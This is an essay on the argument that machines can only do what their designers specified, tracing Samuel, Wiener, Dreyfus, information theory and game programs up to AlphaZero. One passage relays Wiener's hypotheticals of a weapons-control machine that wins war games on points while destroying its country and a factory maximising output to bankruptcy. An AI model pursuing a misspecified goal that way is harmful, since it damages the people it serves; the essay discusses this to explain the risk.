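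Samuel took this side of the argument even though he wrote the first famous learning program, but he didn't deny that machines could outperform people. *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964), a Fortune article based on interviews, reports his explanation of why his program beat him. The program used no technique that a person couldn't know, but its memory, accuracy and speed let it do in a few seconds an unimaginative analysis that would take a person years. Samuel expected that programs would one day modify their own rules, modify the way they modified them, and design more powerful machines. But people would first have to show them how, and he thought this took more understanding than duplicating the intelligence in question, so he concluded that people would always stay ahead of machines.

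Samuel held to this position for decades. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In comments on an earlier paper by Wiener, Samuel (1981) still described Wiener's fears as largely unjustified, yet he also expected computers to move into many areas that Wiener had thought closed to them. Samuel was, if anything, more optimistic than Wiener about what machines would eventually be able to do. They disagreed mainly about whose purposes a machine serves and whether people can keep control of one that works faster than they do.

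### Four claims in one sentence

"A machine can do only what its designers specified" can mean at least four things:

- Every step that the machine takes follows from its program.
- Its designers can foresee what it will do.
- It has only the concepts that they gave it.
- It has only the goals that they gave it.

Samuel mostly defended the first and last claims, and Wiener mostly attacked the second. Only the claims about foresight and concepts would cap ability if true, and much of the argument's appeal comes from switching between these and the others.

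### Does every step follow from the program?

In a literal sense, a machine can reason only about what its designers specify, apart from hardware faults. Bertram Raphael (1977), a computer scientist, granted that Lovelace's argument is true in this sense but denied that it really restricts a computer's intelligence. A program may include an instruction to pick a number at random, but the program still determines what happens to the number. It may also read data that its designers have never seen, in which case each step still follows from the program and the data together.

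This claim is true of every program, so it can't explain why some programs would be unable to do what others do. It applies to a program that adds two numbers and to the computable agents that come arbitrarily close to AIXI's score, and it would apply to a program that played perfect chess. Deriving a limit on ability from it requires the further premise that no program can produce certain abilities, and that premise needs its own argument. Herbert Simon, a Nobel-winning economist and one of the founders of AI, told Staples (1983), in *Computer Intelligence*, that there were "no discernible limits" to the range of things that people could program computers to do.

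Paul Armer of the RAND Corporation answered the doubters by comparing thinking to flight, an argument that Creative Computing (1977) adapted for hobbyists. People wasted a lot of effort on machines that flapped their wings, but they succeeded in flying once they understood aerodynamic lift, even imperfectly. Natural laws keep a bird in the air. If natural laws also govern the brain, people who understood how it processes information could build a machine that processed it in the same way. Such a machine would think by following instructions.

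Armer's comparison makes thinking machines look possible but gives no reason to expect that people will discover the principles. Birds flew long before anyone understood lift, so the comparison also suggests something Samuel overlooked, that a designer's understanding is not the only way to produce something that flies.

### Can the designers foresee the result?

The claim that a machine can reason only about what its designers foresee is false if "foresee" means that the designers could have reached the same answer themselves in the time available. If it were true, no machine could do better than its makers at anything, but Samuel lost to his own checkers program.

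A weaker version of the claim is that designers with unlimited time and paper could work out what the machine will do. This is true of any program whose inputs they know, but it places no practical limit on the machine. At Moravec's estimate of Deep Blue's speed, a person who followed one instruction a second without sleeping would need about 95,000 years to check one second of its work.

Programmers often don't try to foresee what their program will do. Marvin Minsky (1982), in *Why People Think Computers Can't*, explained why with the General Problem Solver, a program that Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Simon wrote in the late 1950s. Its rules have the form "if the difference between what you have and what you want is of kind D, try to reduce it with method M". The program applies a rule whenever it finds that kind of difference, so its programmers don't have to predict when that will be.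 They tell it what sorts of things to try without knowing which will work. Minsky acknowledged that anyone who tries enough things at random will eventually succeed at anything. But this could take longer than the age of the universe, so a useful program needs good rules about what to try and enough compute to try it.

Critics have since objected that Turing replaced originality with surprise. The objection is a good one, because surprise depends on the observer, and Turing admitted that his own came largely from careless calculations. One of his examples also supports the critics. He had written a small program for the computer at Manchester, using only 1,000 units of storage, which answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anybody to learn enough from the answers to predict the next. But a program that scrambles numbers is unpredictable without being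 clever.

Turing expected a version of this reply. He wrote that his critic would credit the surprise to a creative act by the person who felt it. He answered that being surprised takes as much of a creative act when the source is another person or a book. This is true, but it doesn't show that the machine deserves any credit.

The critics' tests also have problems. Holloway requires a system to surprise us even though we fully know it. If fully knowing it includes having worked through all the interactions of its parts, no program can pass, whatever it achieves, and neither can a brain if its cells obey physical laws.

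A machine has reasoned beyond what its designers specified if it finds a correct answer they did not have. In 1956 Newell, Shaw and Simon's Logic Theory Program looked for proofs of theorems in *Principia Mathematica*, Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead's treatise on logic. In at least one case, Burck reported, it found a shorter and more elegant proof than theirs. Its designers had supplied the rules of inference and some advice about what to try, but not the proof. Whether they or the program should get the credit is a separate question, as it is for the games Samuel lost to his own program.

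### Does the machine have only the concepts it was given?

This claim is the most serious of the four. It would cap ability if it were true, and of some programs it is true.

A medical program might ask 20 yes-or-no questions about a patient, such as whether there is a fever, a cough or a rash, then use rules written by experts to choose one of 50 named diseases. One rule might be "if there is a fever, a cough and a shadow on the chest X-ray, conclude pneumonia". Such a program can distinguish 2²⁰ kinds of patient, or just over a million.

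Suppose a new disease appears that resembles influenza, except that patients lose their sense of smell, and none of the program's 20 questions is about smell. An influenza patient and a patient with the new disease may then give the same 20 answers, so the program must return the same diagnosis for both. More computing power would only produce that diagnosis sooner, because the answers don't contain the information needed to tell the two patients apart. Even if patients with the new disease give an unusual set of answers, the program's rules can't lead to a disease that isn't on its list. The best it can do is reach no conclusion, so the specification argument is correct in this case.

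A program that learns its own features from data can make distinctions that its designers did not specify. Suppose that its developers give it each patient's whole medical record, including doctors' notes, laboratory results and scans, but no list of diseases, and train it to predict how long the patient will stay in hospital. When a new disease arrives, the program's predictions for patients who have it are poor, and further training changes its parameters to reduce the errors. If patients whose notes mention that coffee has no smell also have negative influenza tests and unusually long stays, some combination of parameters will come to respond to that pattern, because this improves the predictions. The program has no name for the pattern and could not identify a new disease. But it now separates these patients from the others, which its developers had never thought of doing, and a doctor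 who looked at the group might see what they had in common.

A faster computer lets this program examine more combinations of findings. A record with 1,000 yes-or-no findings has 499,500 pairs that might matter together, and about 166 million groups of three. To examine that many, the program also needs data from more patients, because many of the 166 million combinations will seem to predict a long stay purely by chance.

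Learning does not remove every limit that designers set. If patient records don't mention a lost sense of smell, a diagnostic program that learns from those records cannot take that symptom into account. If its developers train it to choose from a fixed list of 50 diseases, it cannot diagnose any other disease, even if it forms new features. A defender of the specification argument can point out that somebody chose the records, the structure of the network and the quantity to predict. On this view, the designers still specify everything, but at a higher level.

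Wiener gave an example of how such higher-level choices can hold a machine back. Samuel's checkers program was clumsy in the endgame because it used the same strategy at every stage, although different things matter when few pieces remain. More practice with that one strategy would not have fixed this. Wiener suggested a second round of learning for positions with few pieces, which a person would have had to add. He also sorted machines into levels, from those with a fixed policy to those that improve their policy and those that improve how they improve it. He saw no particular level at which machines would have to stop, though he expected the brain to stay ahead at some level for a long time.

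The structure that designers choose limits what a machine can learn, but the limit can be far beyond anything they had in mind. An alphabet restricts what people can write with it, yet people use it to write things its inventors never thought of. Similarly, a few basic instructions are enough for a universal computer, and a large network can represent an enormous number of patterns that its developers have never considered. The limit is low when designers supply the finished concepts, as in the program with 20 questions, but may be very high when they supply only the material from which a machine can build its own.

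### Dreyfus on what people cannot specify

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus gave the claim about concepts its best defence, in work that began in the 1960s and led to his book *What Computers Can't Do*. He argued that AI researchers treated the world as a collection of separate facts connected by rules, an assumption he traced back to the Greeks. He thought human understanding depends instead on practical know-how and a sense of the situation, which people cannot put into rules and so cannot specify for a machine.

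Some AI researchers accepted much of the premise. Burck quotes Oliver Selfridge and Ulric Neisser of MIT, who wrote that a person who picks out a pattern often does not know how, because the basis for the choice is "too complex to be specified explicitly". They were describing a difficulty in their own work on pattern recognition.

In a harsher response, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Seymour Papert (1968) argued that every paragraph of Dreyfus's papers about computers contained technical nonsense, and that his explanation of why machines could play checkers but not chess was entirely muddled. Machines later beat the world chess champion, which supported Papert on that point. They did so without anything much like a grandmaster's intuition, which suggests that a task people do with know-how may not require it.

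Dreyfus's argument about specification has held up better. Programs that learned outperformed programs with handwritten rules, as in Moravec's example of reading printed text. In the introduction to a new edition of his book, Dreyfus (1992) called his position "a view of a bygone period of history" and no longer a controversial one. He described the dream that was ending as Turing's suggestion that a computer "programmed with rules and facts" might behave intelligently. That description omits the last part of Turing's paper, where Turing gave up on writing out an adult mind and proposed teaching a child machine.

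The omission matters because Dreyfus's argument supports the specification argument only if someone must explicitly state everything a machine uses. A learning program can pick up a pattern from examples even when the people who supplied the examples can't describe it. The difficulty Dreyfus found is therefore a strong reason to expect little from handwritten rules, whatever computer they run on, but a much weaker reason to expect little from machines in general.

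### Does the machine have only the goals it was given?

Samuel's strongest conviction was that machines have no will of their own. Even if he was right, a machine could be extremely good at pursuing the goals that people gave it. AIXI, for example, has the highest possible universal intelligence, yet it does not choose what earns it reward.

Choosing good questions is arguably a large part of intelligence, particularly in science, and a machine could do much of it under Samuel's claim, because he allowed for subsidiary intentions that a machine derives from the ones it was given. A program whose goal is to prove a hard theorem may need to find easier ones to prove first, and nobody has to list them. A broader goal leaves more of the choosing to the machine. This fourth claim is about independence, since it rules out a machine that takes up a purpose unconnected to anything its makers specified.

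Wiener's worry did not depend on such independence. He imagined a learning machine that controls nuclear weapons and trains on war games, since nobody could train it on real wars. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country really wants, the machine may find a policy that wins on points but destroys the country. A more ordinary example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsold bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. In both cases the machine has exactly the goal it was given, but people specified the wrong goal, and the machine's ability made their mistake worse.

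### Does the argument apply to brains as well?

Nobody chooses their genes or their first teachers. Turing asked who could be certain that his own "original work" was not "simply the growth of the seed planted in him by teaching", or the result of following well-known general principles. According to Burck, Newell and Simon held that genes program a person at birth, and that the person's talents then depend on how he or she absorbs what life supplies. In their view, a human being is no more and no less determinate than a computer.

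If human thoughts also follow from earlier specifications, the specification argument would apply to people too, yet people invented calculus and the computer. Either a thought can follow from a specification and still be original, or people have never originated anything and the lack of originality has not held them back.

One way to resist the comparison is to deny that human thought follows from genes, teaching and experience. Samuel seems to have done this, since he treated the idea that people's actions are mechanical as obviously unacceptable, and Marks's view that AI will never be creative suggests a similar position. But this is a claim about human beings, and facts about how computers work cannot establish it. Anyone who holds it needs to explain what people have beyond genes, teaching and experience, and give a reason to think that ability depends on it.

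Another reply is that genes are unlike a program because nobody wrote them. Believers in intelligent design, such as the Discovery Institute, would not want to use this reply. For everyone else, it creates a new difficulty for Samuel, who held that making an intelligent machine takes more understanding than the intelligence itself. Natural selection produced people capable of understanding without having any understanding itself. Turing had compared his search for a good child machine to evolution for this reason, and he hoped that an experimenter who could see the cause of a weakness would make faster progress than evolution.

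A third reply is that people bring much more to their work than instructions. Burck lists an inherited temper, an overactive thyroid, frustrations, superstitions, and a lifetime of conscious and unconscious learning. This may well explain why a particular program writes dull music, but the difference is in what the person and the program have taken in, and developers can give a machine more.

The comparison with brains does not show that any known method of training can do for a machine what evolution and upbringing did for people. Turing admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his view, and thought that only building the machines and trying them would provide really satisfactory support. Lovelace had similarly thought, in Note G, that only the actual engine and experience of its results could settle to everyone's satisfaction whether it could follow mathematical analysis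 to its full extent.

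## Can a computation yield knowledge that was not put into it?

Samuel's remark that nothing comes out of a machine except what went in has a mathematical counterpart, a theorem that applies to every program on every computer. Whether the theorem supports the specification argument depends on what counts as information.

### Information in and information out

In 1948, Claude Shannon published a theory that measures information by the uncertainty it removes. An outcome with probability P carries log₂(1/P) bits, so a fair coin toss carries one bit and a die roll about 2.58. The average over all possible outcomes is the entropy of the source. If someone rolls a die out of sight and says only that the number is even, the listener gains one bit and still lacks about 1.58.

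The data-processing inequality states that no calculation can supply the missing part. Let W be the fact of interest, X the data that someone collected about it, and Y anything computed from X alone. Then

I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W)

where I(X; W), the mutual information, is the number of bits by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about W on average. A computer that receives the word "even" can guess two, four or six. It will be right one time in three, whether it runs for a second or for a billion years.

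Shannon's measure requires a source with probabilities. Kolmogorov complexity, named after the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov, applies to a single object such as a file. It is the K that Legg and Hutter use to weight environments: K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x and then stops. Suppose that a program f turns an input x into an output f(x). Anyone can build a program that prints f(x) by joining the shortest program for x, the shortest program for f, and a brief instruction that feeds x to f. The shortest program for f(x) can't be longer than this one, so

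K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c

where c is the length of the instruction. For a given f, the last two terms are fixed, so f adds at most a constant to the complexity of whatever it receives. A 2,000-bit program that works on a 10,000-bit file might run for a century and fill a warehouse with disks, but the complexity of its output would be at most about 12,000 bits.

*Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* proves that deterministic processing cannot increase the information one string holds about another by more than a constant. Random choices hardly help. According to *Algorithmic Statistics*, the chance that a randomised computation gains d bits of information about another string is at most a constant times 2^(−d), so the maximum chance halves with each additional bit.

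The inequality for K, applied to a machine, is close to what Samuel said. K(f) represents what the programmers wrote, K(x) represents the data they supplied, and the output contains no more information than the two together. That total may be very large for a program that learns from data, but it is very small for one that starts with only the rules of a game.

### Small theories and small predictors

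The mathematician Gregory Chaitin used the same measure to establish a limit on proof. A formal theory is a set of axioms and rules from which a computer could list every theorem. Chaitin showed that every theory that proves no falsehoods has a number L for which it cannot prove K(x) > L for any particular string x, even though K(x) > L for all but finitely many strings.

To see why, suppose a small theory could prove that a particular string has complexity above a million bits. A computer could then list the theory's theorems until it reached the first such theorem, and print the string it describes. The program needs only the axioms, a procedure for listing theorems and the number one million, which together take far less than a million bits. A short program would therefore print a string that no short program can print, which is a contradiction.

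L is roughly the size of the theory. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) illustrates the theorem with a limit of 5,000 bits for ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory. Nearly all 6,000-bit strings are more complex than that, because there are too few short programs to print them all, but ZFC cannot prove that any particular one is. *Around Kolmogorov complexity* (2015) gives 100,000 as a rough upper estimate of the limit for most natural choices. In *Is Complexity a Source of Incompleteness?*, Calude and Jürgensen prove more generally that, under a suitable measure of complexity, the theorems of a theory cannot be much more complex than the theory itself.

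Shane Legg found a similar limit for programs that predict. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, a predictor reads a sequence of zeros and ones and guesses the next symbol. It has learned the sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. Legg allows it unlimited time, memory and data. But for any predictor, someone can write a program that runs the predictor and outputs the opposite of each guess, so the predictor is always wrong. This program is only a few instructions longer than the predictor. A predictor that can learn every sequence up to complexity n must therefore have a complexity of about n or more itself. Legg also proves that once n passes a certain size, probably around 1,000, no one can prove that a particular predictor has this ability.

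These theorems seem to favour the specification argument, because they limit what a small program or theory can do however long it runs. Yet Legg also describes one short predictor that learns any sequence whose nth symbol some program can produce within 2ⁿ steps, for all large n. After seeing n symbols, it runs every program of up to n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps each, keeps those whose output matches the sequence so far, and uses the first of them in a fixed order to predict the next symbol. After 100 symbols, this takes up to about 6 × 10⁶⁰ steps, so nobody will ever run it that far. The sequences it can't learn are practically impossible to compute, so with enough time it could learn any sequence that a machine could actually produce.

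Chaitin's theorem limits only what a theory can prove about the complexity of strings, so it does not apply to chess. If White can force a win from some position, the ordinary axioms of arithmetic are enough to prove it, because a proof can go through every line of play.

### From the rules to the best moves

Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time. It measures the length of the shortest program that prints x, even if that program would take longer than the age of the universe to finish. An observer with unlimited time could work out every good move from the rules of chess alone.

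Two players take turns removing one, three or four counters from a heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. A game that starts with 100 counters can go about 4 × 10²⁰ ways, too many for either player to follow. Working upwards from the empty heap is much quicker. A player facing no counters has already lost, a player facing one takes it and wins, and a player facing two can only take one, leaving the other for the opponent to take. In general, a heap is winning if some move leaves the opponent with a losing heap.

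| Counters left | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player to move | loses | wins | loses | wins | wins | wins | wins | loses | wins | loses | wins |
| A winning move: take | – | 1 | – | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | – | 1 | – | 1 |

Each entry takes at most three look-ups, so a computer could extend the table to a million counters with about three million look-ups. The long table has hardly more Kolmogorov complexity than the rules, because a short program can generate it and the number one million takes only about 20 bits to write. Its Shannon entropy is zero, because the rules determine every entry. Yet a player can use the table to win from any winning heap, which someone who knows only the rules may not know how to do.

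In the table, the results for 7 to 10 counters are the same as those for 0 to 3. Since each result depends only on the four before it, the first seven must repeat for ever. The player to move therefore loses exactly when the number of counters leaves a remainder of 0 or 2 on division by seven. A million leaves a remainder of 1, so a player who faces a million counters should take one. Eleven small calculations have produced a fact about heaps of every size that the person who wrote the rules need not have known.

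Chess has no known shortcut as simple as this. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, note that its rules fit into a few hundred bytes, and that a short program could find perfect play by exhaustive search, given enough time. AlphaZero, which learned chess without any human games, stores what it learned in tens of millions of parameters, which would be unnecessary if anyone could finish that search. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026) makes a similar point about physics, where running a simulation turns implicit structure into a form researchers can use.

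Holloway argues in Mind Matters that people can always completely understand a Turing machine because its parts are so simple. But the rules of the counter game are also simple, and a person can understand them without knowing who wins from a heap of 100.

### A measure for observers with limited compute

Finzi and colleagues propose a measure of information that depends on how much compute the observer has. Suppose that someone wants to send a large body of data in as few bits as possible. The sender can first send a program that predicts the data, then whatever corrections the predictions need. A longer program is worth sending only if it saves more bits in corrections than it costs. Among all programs P that run within a time limit T, the sender therefore picks the one that minimises

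|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

where |P| is the length of the program, P(X) is the probability that it gives to the data X, and E is the average over the data that might occur. The length of the chosen program is the *epiplexity* of the data, short for epistemic complexity. The other term is the time-bounded entropy. Epiplexity measures how much structure an observer with this much time can make use of, and the time-bounded entropy measures how much still looks random.

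A string that alternates between 0 and 1 has low epiplexity because a very short program predicts it. A string of coin tosses also has low epiplexity, because no program can predict it and a longer one would do no better.

By this measure, a deterministic program can create information. A pseudorandom generator stretches a random seed of k bits into a much longer string of n bits that no fast program can distinguish from coin tosses. The Shannon entropy of the output is at most k bits, but Finzi and colleagues prove that its time-bounded entropy for fast observers is nearly n. The proof assumes that such generators exist, which cryptographers rely on but nobody has proved. However, the generator creates apparent randomness, and its output has almost no epiplexity.

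The researchers also tested whether computation can create structure, using elementary cellular automata, which are rows of cells that are either on or off. A cell's next state depends only on its own state and those of its two neighbours. Eight bits specify a rule, one for each combination of three cells, so there are 256 rules. They applied three of these rules for 48 steps to rows of 64 cells and trained neural networks to predict the last row from the first.

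| Rule | Progress of the networks | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | almost immediate success | low | low |
| 30 | none | maximal | almost none |
| 54 | slow, continuing with more compute | medium | high |

The rules are equally long and ran for the same number of steps, but only rule 54 produced much that a network could learn. Computation can therefore create usable structure from a very short description, but more computation doesn't guarantee it.

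A further experiment, with 64 steps, suggests that the networks had learned more than the eight bits of rule 54. Networks that predicted the last row directly gained epiplexity as their compute grew, probably because they learned how small patterns move along the row and collide. Other networks predicted the row at 16 stages along the way. Above a certain amount of compute, these networks did better and their epiplexity fell abruptly, as one would expect if they had found the short rule and had enough compute to apply it repeatedly. An observer with less compute may therefore need to learn more than one with more compute, although Finzi and colleagues think that extra compute will usually reveal more structure in natural data.

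Networks can also learn a skill that the program behind their data never used. In one test, a program chose random probabilities for which symbol would follow each of eight symbols, and used them to generate a sequence of 512 symbols. The networks received the sequence but only some of the probabilities. To predict well, they had to estimate the missing ones from the symbols so far, which the program never had to do because it had them all. The networks learned to do this, and their errors fell to the theoretical minimum.

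The order of the data affects what a network learns, although it makes no difference to the total information on Shannon's measure. Finzi and colleagues trained networks on recorded chess games, with either the moves or the final position first. Working out the final position from the moves is easy, but the reverse is hard. Training with the position first gave higher epiplexity, a measure of how much structure a model has absorbed. After further training on 50,000 examples, the position-first network was clearly better than the moves-first network at judging which side was ahead, but only equally good at chess puzzles. The researchers stress that the structure a model absorbs may or may not help with a given task.

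The mathematical theory is less advanced than the experiments. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, Finzi and colleagues prove that some data have epiplexity that grows at least as fast as the logarithm of their length, a very modest amount of structure. Their quicker method of estimating epiplexity, based on how a network's errors fall during training, usually gives a figure several times higher than their more rigorous method, though the two mostly rank datasets alike.

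A defender of the specification argument could also cite *Financial Epiplexity* (2026), which applies the measure to simulated markets. It notes that the epiplexity of a simulator's output can collapse once the learner receives the simulator's code. In that sense, everything in the output was already in the code. But the code can replace learning only if the learner has time to run it, and an exhaustive search of chess would take too long for anyone to run.

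More compute can extract only a limited amount of structure from a fixed body of data. Finzi and colleagues use published scaling laws to derive a limit that epiplexity, their measure of this structure, approaches as compute grows. With their figures for language, the limit for a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) is about 90 billion bits, or 11 gigabytes. Ten times as much text would raise it about fivefold.

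### What a learner has to assume

Data alone never determine what comes next, which is why the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 could continue with either 10 or 58. The no free lunch theorems generalize this point. In 1996, David Wolpert proved that every learning method gets 50% of unseen cases right on average across all possible yes-or-no problems, weighted equally.

Suppose a learner knows which of three mushrooms are poisonous and has to guess about a fourth. For every possible world in which the fourth is poisonous, there is another in which the first three are the same and the fourth is harmless. Any method that guesses correctly in one of these worlds is wrong in the other, however much computing power it has.

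Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) reply in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that the theorem averages over the wrong problems, because nearly all the problems it counts have no pattern. They prove that no model of limited size can do appreciably better than chance on a large enough dataset if the answers are random. To show that real datasets are different, they used trained networks to compress the answers in a range of them, which would be practically impossible if the answers were random.

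Networks designed for photographs could also learn from tables about advertising clicks and airline delays, once the tables were rearranged to look like images. Language models shared a bias toward simple patterns. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, gave much higher probability to number sequences that came from short formulas, and the bias was stronger in its more capable versions. Even untrained models with random parameters had some of this bias.

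The specification argument is right that a learner needs something besides data. The learner's designers have to build in an assumption, but it can be as general as "simple patterns are more likely", which seems to work for both photographs and flight delays. Such a general assumption sets no obvious limit on what a machine can learn. It is still an assumption about the world, however, and no amount of computing can show that it will continue to hold. David Hume raised this problem about human reasoning in the eighteenth century.

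### Facts that the data leave open

The data-processing inequality matters most when the data fit more than one state of the world. Suppose nobody has measured the height of a certain mountain. A computer with every existing map and photograph may be able to narrow the range of possible heights and work out which new measurement would help most. But if two heights fit all of its data, it cannot calculate which is correct, and somebody has to measure the mountain.

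The players may know just as little about who wins the counter game from a heap of 100, but the rules allow only one answer, so the inequality doesn't limit what a machine can find out. The same is true of chess and Go. A program that has their rules can also generate as many games to learn from as it has time to play.

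## How did machines come to beat human experts at games?

The rules of checkers, chess and Go determine which moves are best, but a player still needs skill to find those moves in a reasonable time. Early programmers tried to build much of that skill into their programs. By 2017, programmers were supplying almost none of it, and their programs were far stronger than any human.

### Samuel's checkers program

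No program of the 1950s could follow every line of play in checkers to the end. Burck put the number of possible choices in a game at 10⁴⁰. Arthur Samuel's program instead looked a few moves ahead and scored the positions it reached. The score was a weighted sum of features, such as control of the centre and freedom to move. Samuel listed 38 features, and the program used 16 of them at a time. It set their weights itself and replaced features that seemed to contribute little.

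The program learned partly by storing positions it had already analysed. It also compared its scores for a position before and after looking a few moves ahead. The second score was usually more accurate, so the program adjusted its weights to bring the first score closer to it. Much of the practice came from games between two versions of the program.

Nothing in this procedure tied the scores to winning. A program that scored every position as zero would make its two scores agree perfectly but play terribly. Samuel avoided this by choosing a fixed weight for having more pieces than the opponent.

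Samuel's checkers program needed less than a day of practice to play better than he did. It ran on an IBM 704, which could do about 12,000 floating-point additions a second. Wiener observed that tricks that beat a learning machine early on might later stop working.

Samuel's checkers program played better than Samuel, but he was not an expert, and the program was still well below the best human players. In 1962 it won a widely publicised game against Robert Nealey, a Connecticut player billed as a master. Nealey won a return match by mail the next year, with one win and five draws. In 1966 the program lost all eight of its games against Walter Hellman and Derek Oldbury, two of the best players in the world.

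### Deep Blue

Chess took longer than many researchers expected. Burck reports that in 1957 Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world champion within ten years. In 1960 some of Wiener's friends expected a machine to play master-level chess in 10 to 25 years. IBM's Deep Blue lost a match to Garry Kasparov in 1996 and won the rematch in May 1997 by 3½ points to 2½.

Deep Blue's makers supplied nearly all of its chess knowledge. Its evaluation function used about 8,000 features of a position, and the team set the features' weights largely by hand, with advice from grandmasters. They also gave it a library of openings and a database of grandmaster games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) describes the engines of that generation as relying largely on human knowledge that expert programmers had encoded.

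The rest was search. With 480 special-purpose chips, Deep Blue examined between 100 and 200 million positions a second. It saved time with a method called alpha-beta pruning. Suppose the program has already found a move that keeps the game level and is now considering another. If one reply to the new move wins the program's queen for nothing, the program can skip the other replies, because it already has a better move.

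None of Deep Blue's programmers could have played Kasparov on equal terms, but their program beat him using only the concepts they gave it. Those concepts were enough in chess because a rough evaluation becomes much more reliable when a program applies it many moves ahead. For example, a rule that values a queen at nine pawns can't detect a trap that wins the queen in five moves. But if the program looks six moves ahead, it reaches positions in which the queen is gone, and the same rule then counts the loss.

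### AlphaGo

This approach failed in Go. A typical position offers about 250 legal moves, compared with about 35 in chess, and it is hard to write rules for judging which of two positions is better. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), nobody found successful rules of thumb for Go, so programs had to learn from recorded games or by playing against themselves.

AlphaGo, a Go program from the Google company DeepMind, combined neural networks with search. Its developers first trained a network on about 30 million positions from games between strong human players, until it predicted the human move 57% of the time. The network then improved by playing against earlier versions of itself, and a second network learned from such games to estimate who would win from a given position. A search program used both networks to choose moves. In March 2016 AlphaGo, running on 48 TPUs (Google's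 AI chips), beat Lee Sedol, one of the greatest players of his generation, four games to one.

Move 37 of the second game surprised both Lee and the commentators. AlphaGo had first learned from human games, but further learning and search led it to a strong move that experts had not considered. Lee won the fourth game with an unexpected move of his own, which AlphaGo answered badly.

### How AlphaZero learns

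In 2017 DeepMind removed the human games. AlphaGo Zero learned Go from its rules and self-play, and after three days of training it beat the version that had played Lee by 100 games to none. AlphaZero then applied a more general form of the method to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe the training, which starts from a network with random parameters and repeats the following steps:

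1. **The network proposes moves.** It reads a position and gives each legal move a probability. It also estimates the result of the game as a value v between −1 (a loss) and 1 (a win). Suppose that it gives move A 60%, move B 30% and move C 10%, and that v is 0.1.
2. **A tree search improves on the proposal.** The program explores many continuations, say 100. In each position it favours moves that the network considers probable, that it has tried less often, and that have led to good values. It starts mostly with A. If A turns out to lose a knight three moves later, the average value of A falls and the program tries B more often. By the end it might have tried A 20 times, B 70 times and C 10 times.
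3. **The program plays the game out.** It chooses moves for both sides in this way until the game ends. The rules then give the result z, which is −1, 0 or 1.
4. **Training moves the network towards the improved choice.** The network's parameters change so that its probabilities come closer to the search's 20%, 70% and 10%, and its value comes closer to the actual result. The next games use the new parameters.

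The training reduces the quantity

l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

where p(a) is the probability that the network gave to move a, π(a) is the share that the search gave it, and θ stands for the parameters. If the player in the example goes on to win, the first term is (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81. The second is about 1.18 and would fall to its minimum of 0.80 if the network had proposed the search's percentages itself. The last term discourages very large parameters.

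At first the network's proposals are worthless and the games are close to random. But some games end in checkmate, and from these the network learns to recognise positions just before the end. The search can then steer towards those positions from a move or two earlier, so the network learns to recognise the earlier positions too. The network learns backwards from the end of the game, much as the table for the counter game grew from the empty heap.

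Samuel's program had also used look-ahead to correct its initial evaluations of positions. Unlike that program, AlphaZero forms its own features and uses the result of each game to keep its evaluations tied to winning.

### Why the loop can pass its makers' skill

AlphaZero's network is trained to match the moves chosen by a search that uses the same network, and no step compares its moves with a person's. A program trained only to copy expert moves meets its training goal best when it plays exactly like the experts. AlphaZero can keep learning as long as the search improves on the network's first choice, whether the network plays like a beginner or better than any human.

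AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself. For comparison, its developers trained a similar network on human games. That network predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but it played worse.

AlphaZero's developers still chose the form of the network, the search method, the quantity to minimise and the way to encode the board. But the only chess knowledge they gave it was the rules, and it came to play better than anyone alive. Samuel's 1960 remark that nothing comes out of a machine except what went in is true of AlphaZero only if "what went in" includes every consequence of the rules.

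The loop does not guarantee perfect play. The network stops improving if the search no longer finds better moves than the network proposes. A mistake can also persist if both sides make it, because it may not change who wins.

### What AlphaZero's results cost

For each game, Silver and colleagues used 5,000 TPUs to play the training games and 64 newer ones to adjust the network. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a leading chess program, after four hours, and Elmo, a champion shogi program, after less than two. After eight hours, it passed the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee. The 5,000 chips had a combined peak speed of about 4.6 × 10¹⁷ simple operations a second, roughly 150,000 times Moravec's figure for Deep Blue, although the two kinds of operation are not strictly comparable.

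Training took 700,000 steps of 4,096 positions each, about 2.9 billion in total. A person who looked at one position every second without sleeping would need 91 years to see them all.

| Opponent, 100 games | AlphaZero won | Drawn | AlphaZero lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish (chess) | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Elmo (shogi) | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| AlphaGo Zero after three days' training (Go) | 60 | – | 40 |

In its matches against Stockfish, AlphaZero needed only four TPUs. It examined 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, because its neural network concentrated the search on promising moves. In effect, the developers had used computing power in training so that the finished program could search less.

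Critics objected that the match handicapped Stockfish, which had a fixed minute for each move and little memory for its 64 processor threads. In 2018, DeepMind reported a longer match under more normal time limits, in which AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games and lost six.

### What AlphaZero found for itself

Silver and colleagues found that AlphaZero discovered and frequently played each of the 12 most popular human openings during its training.

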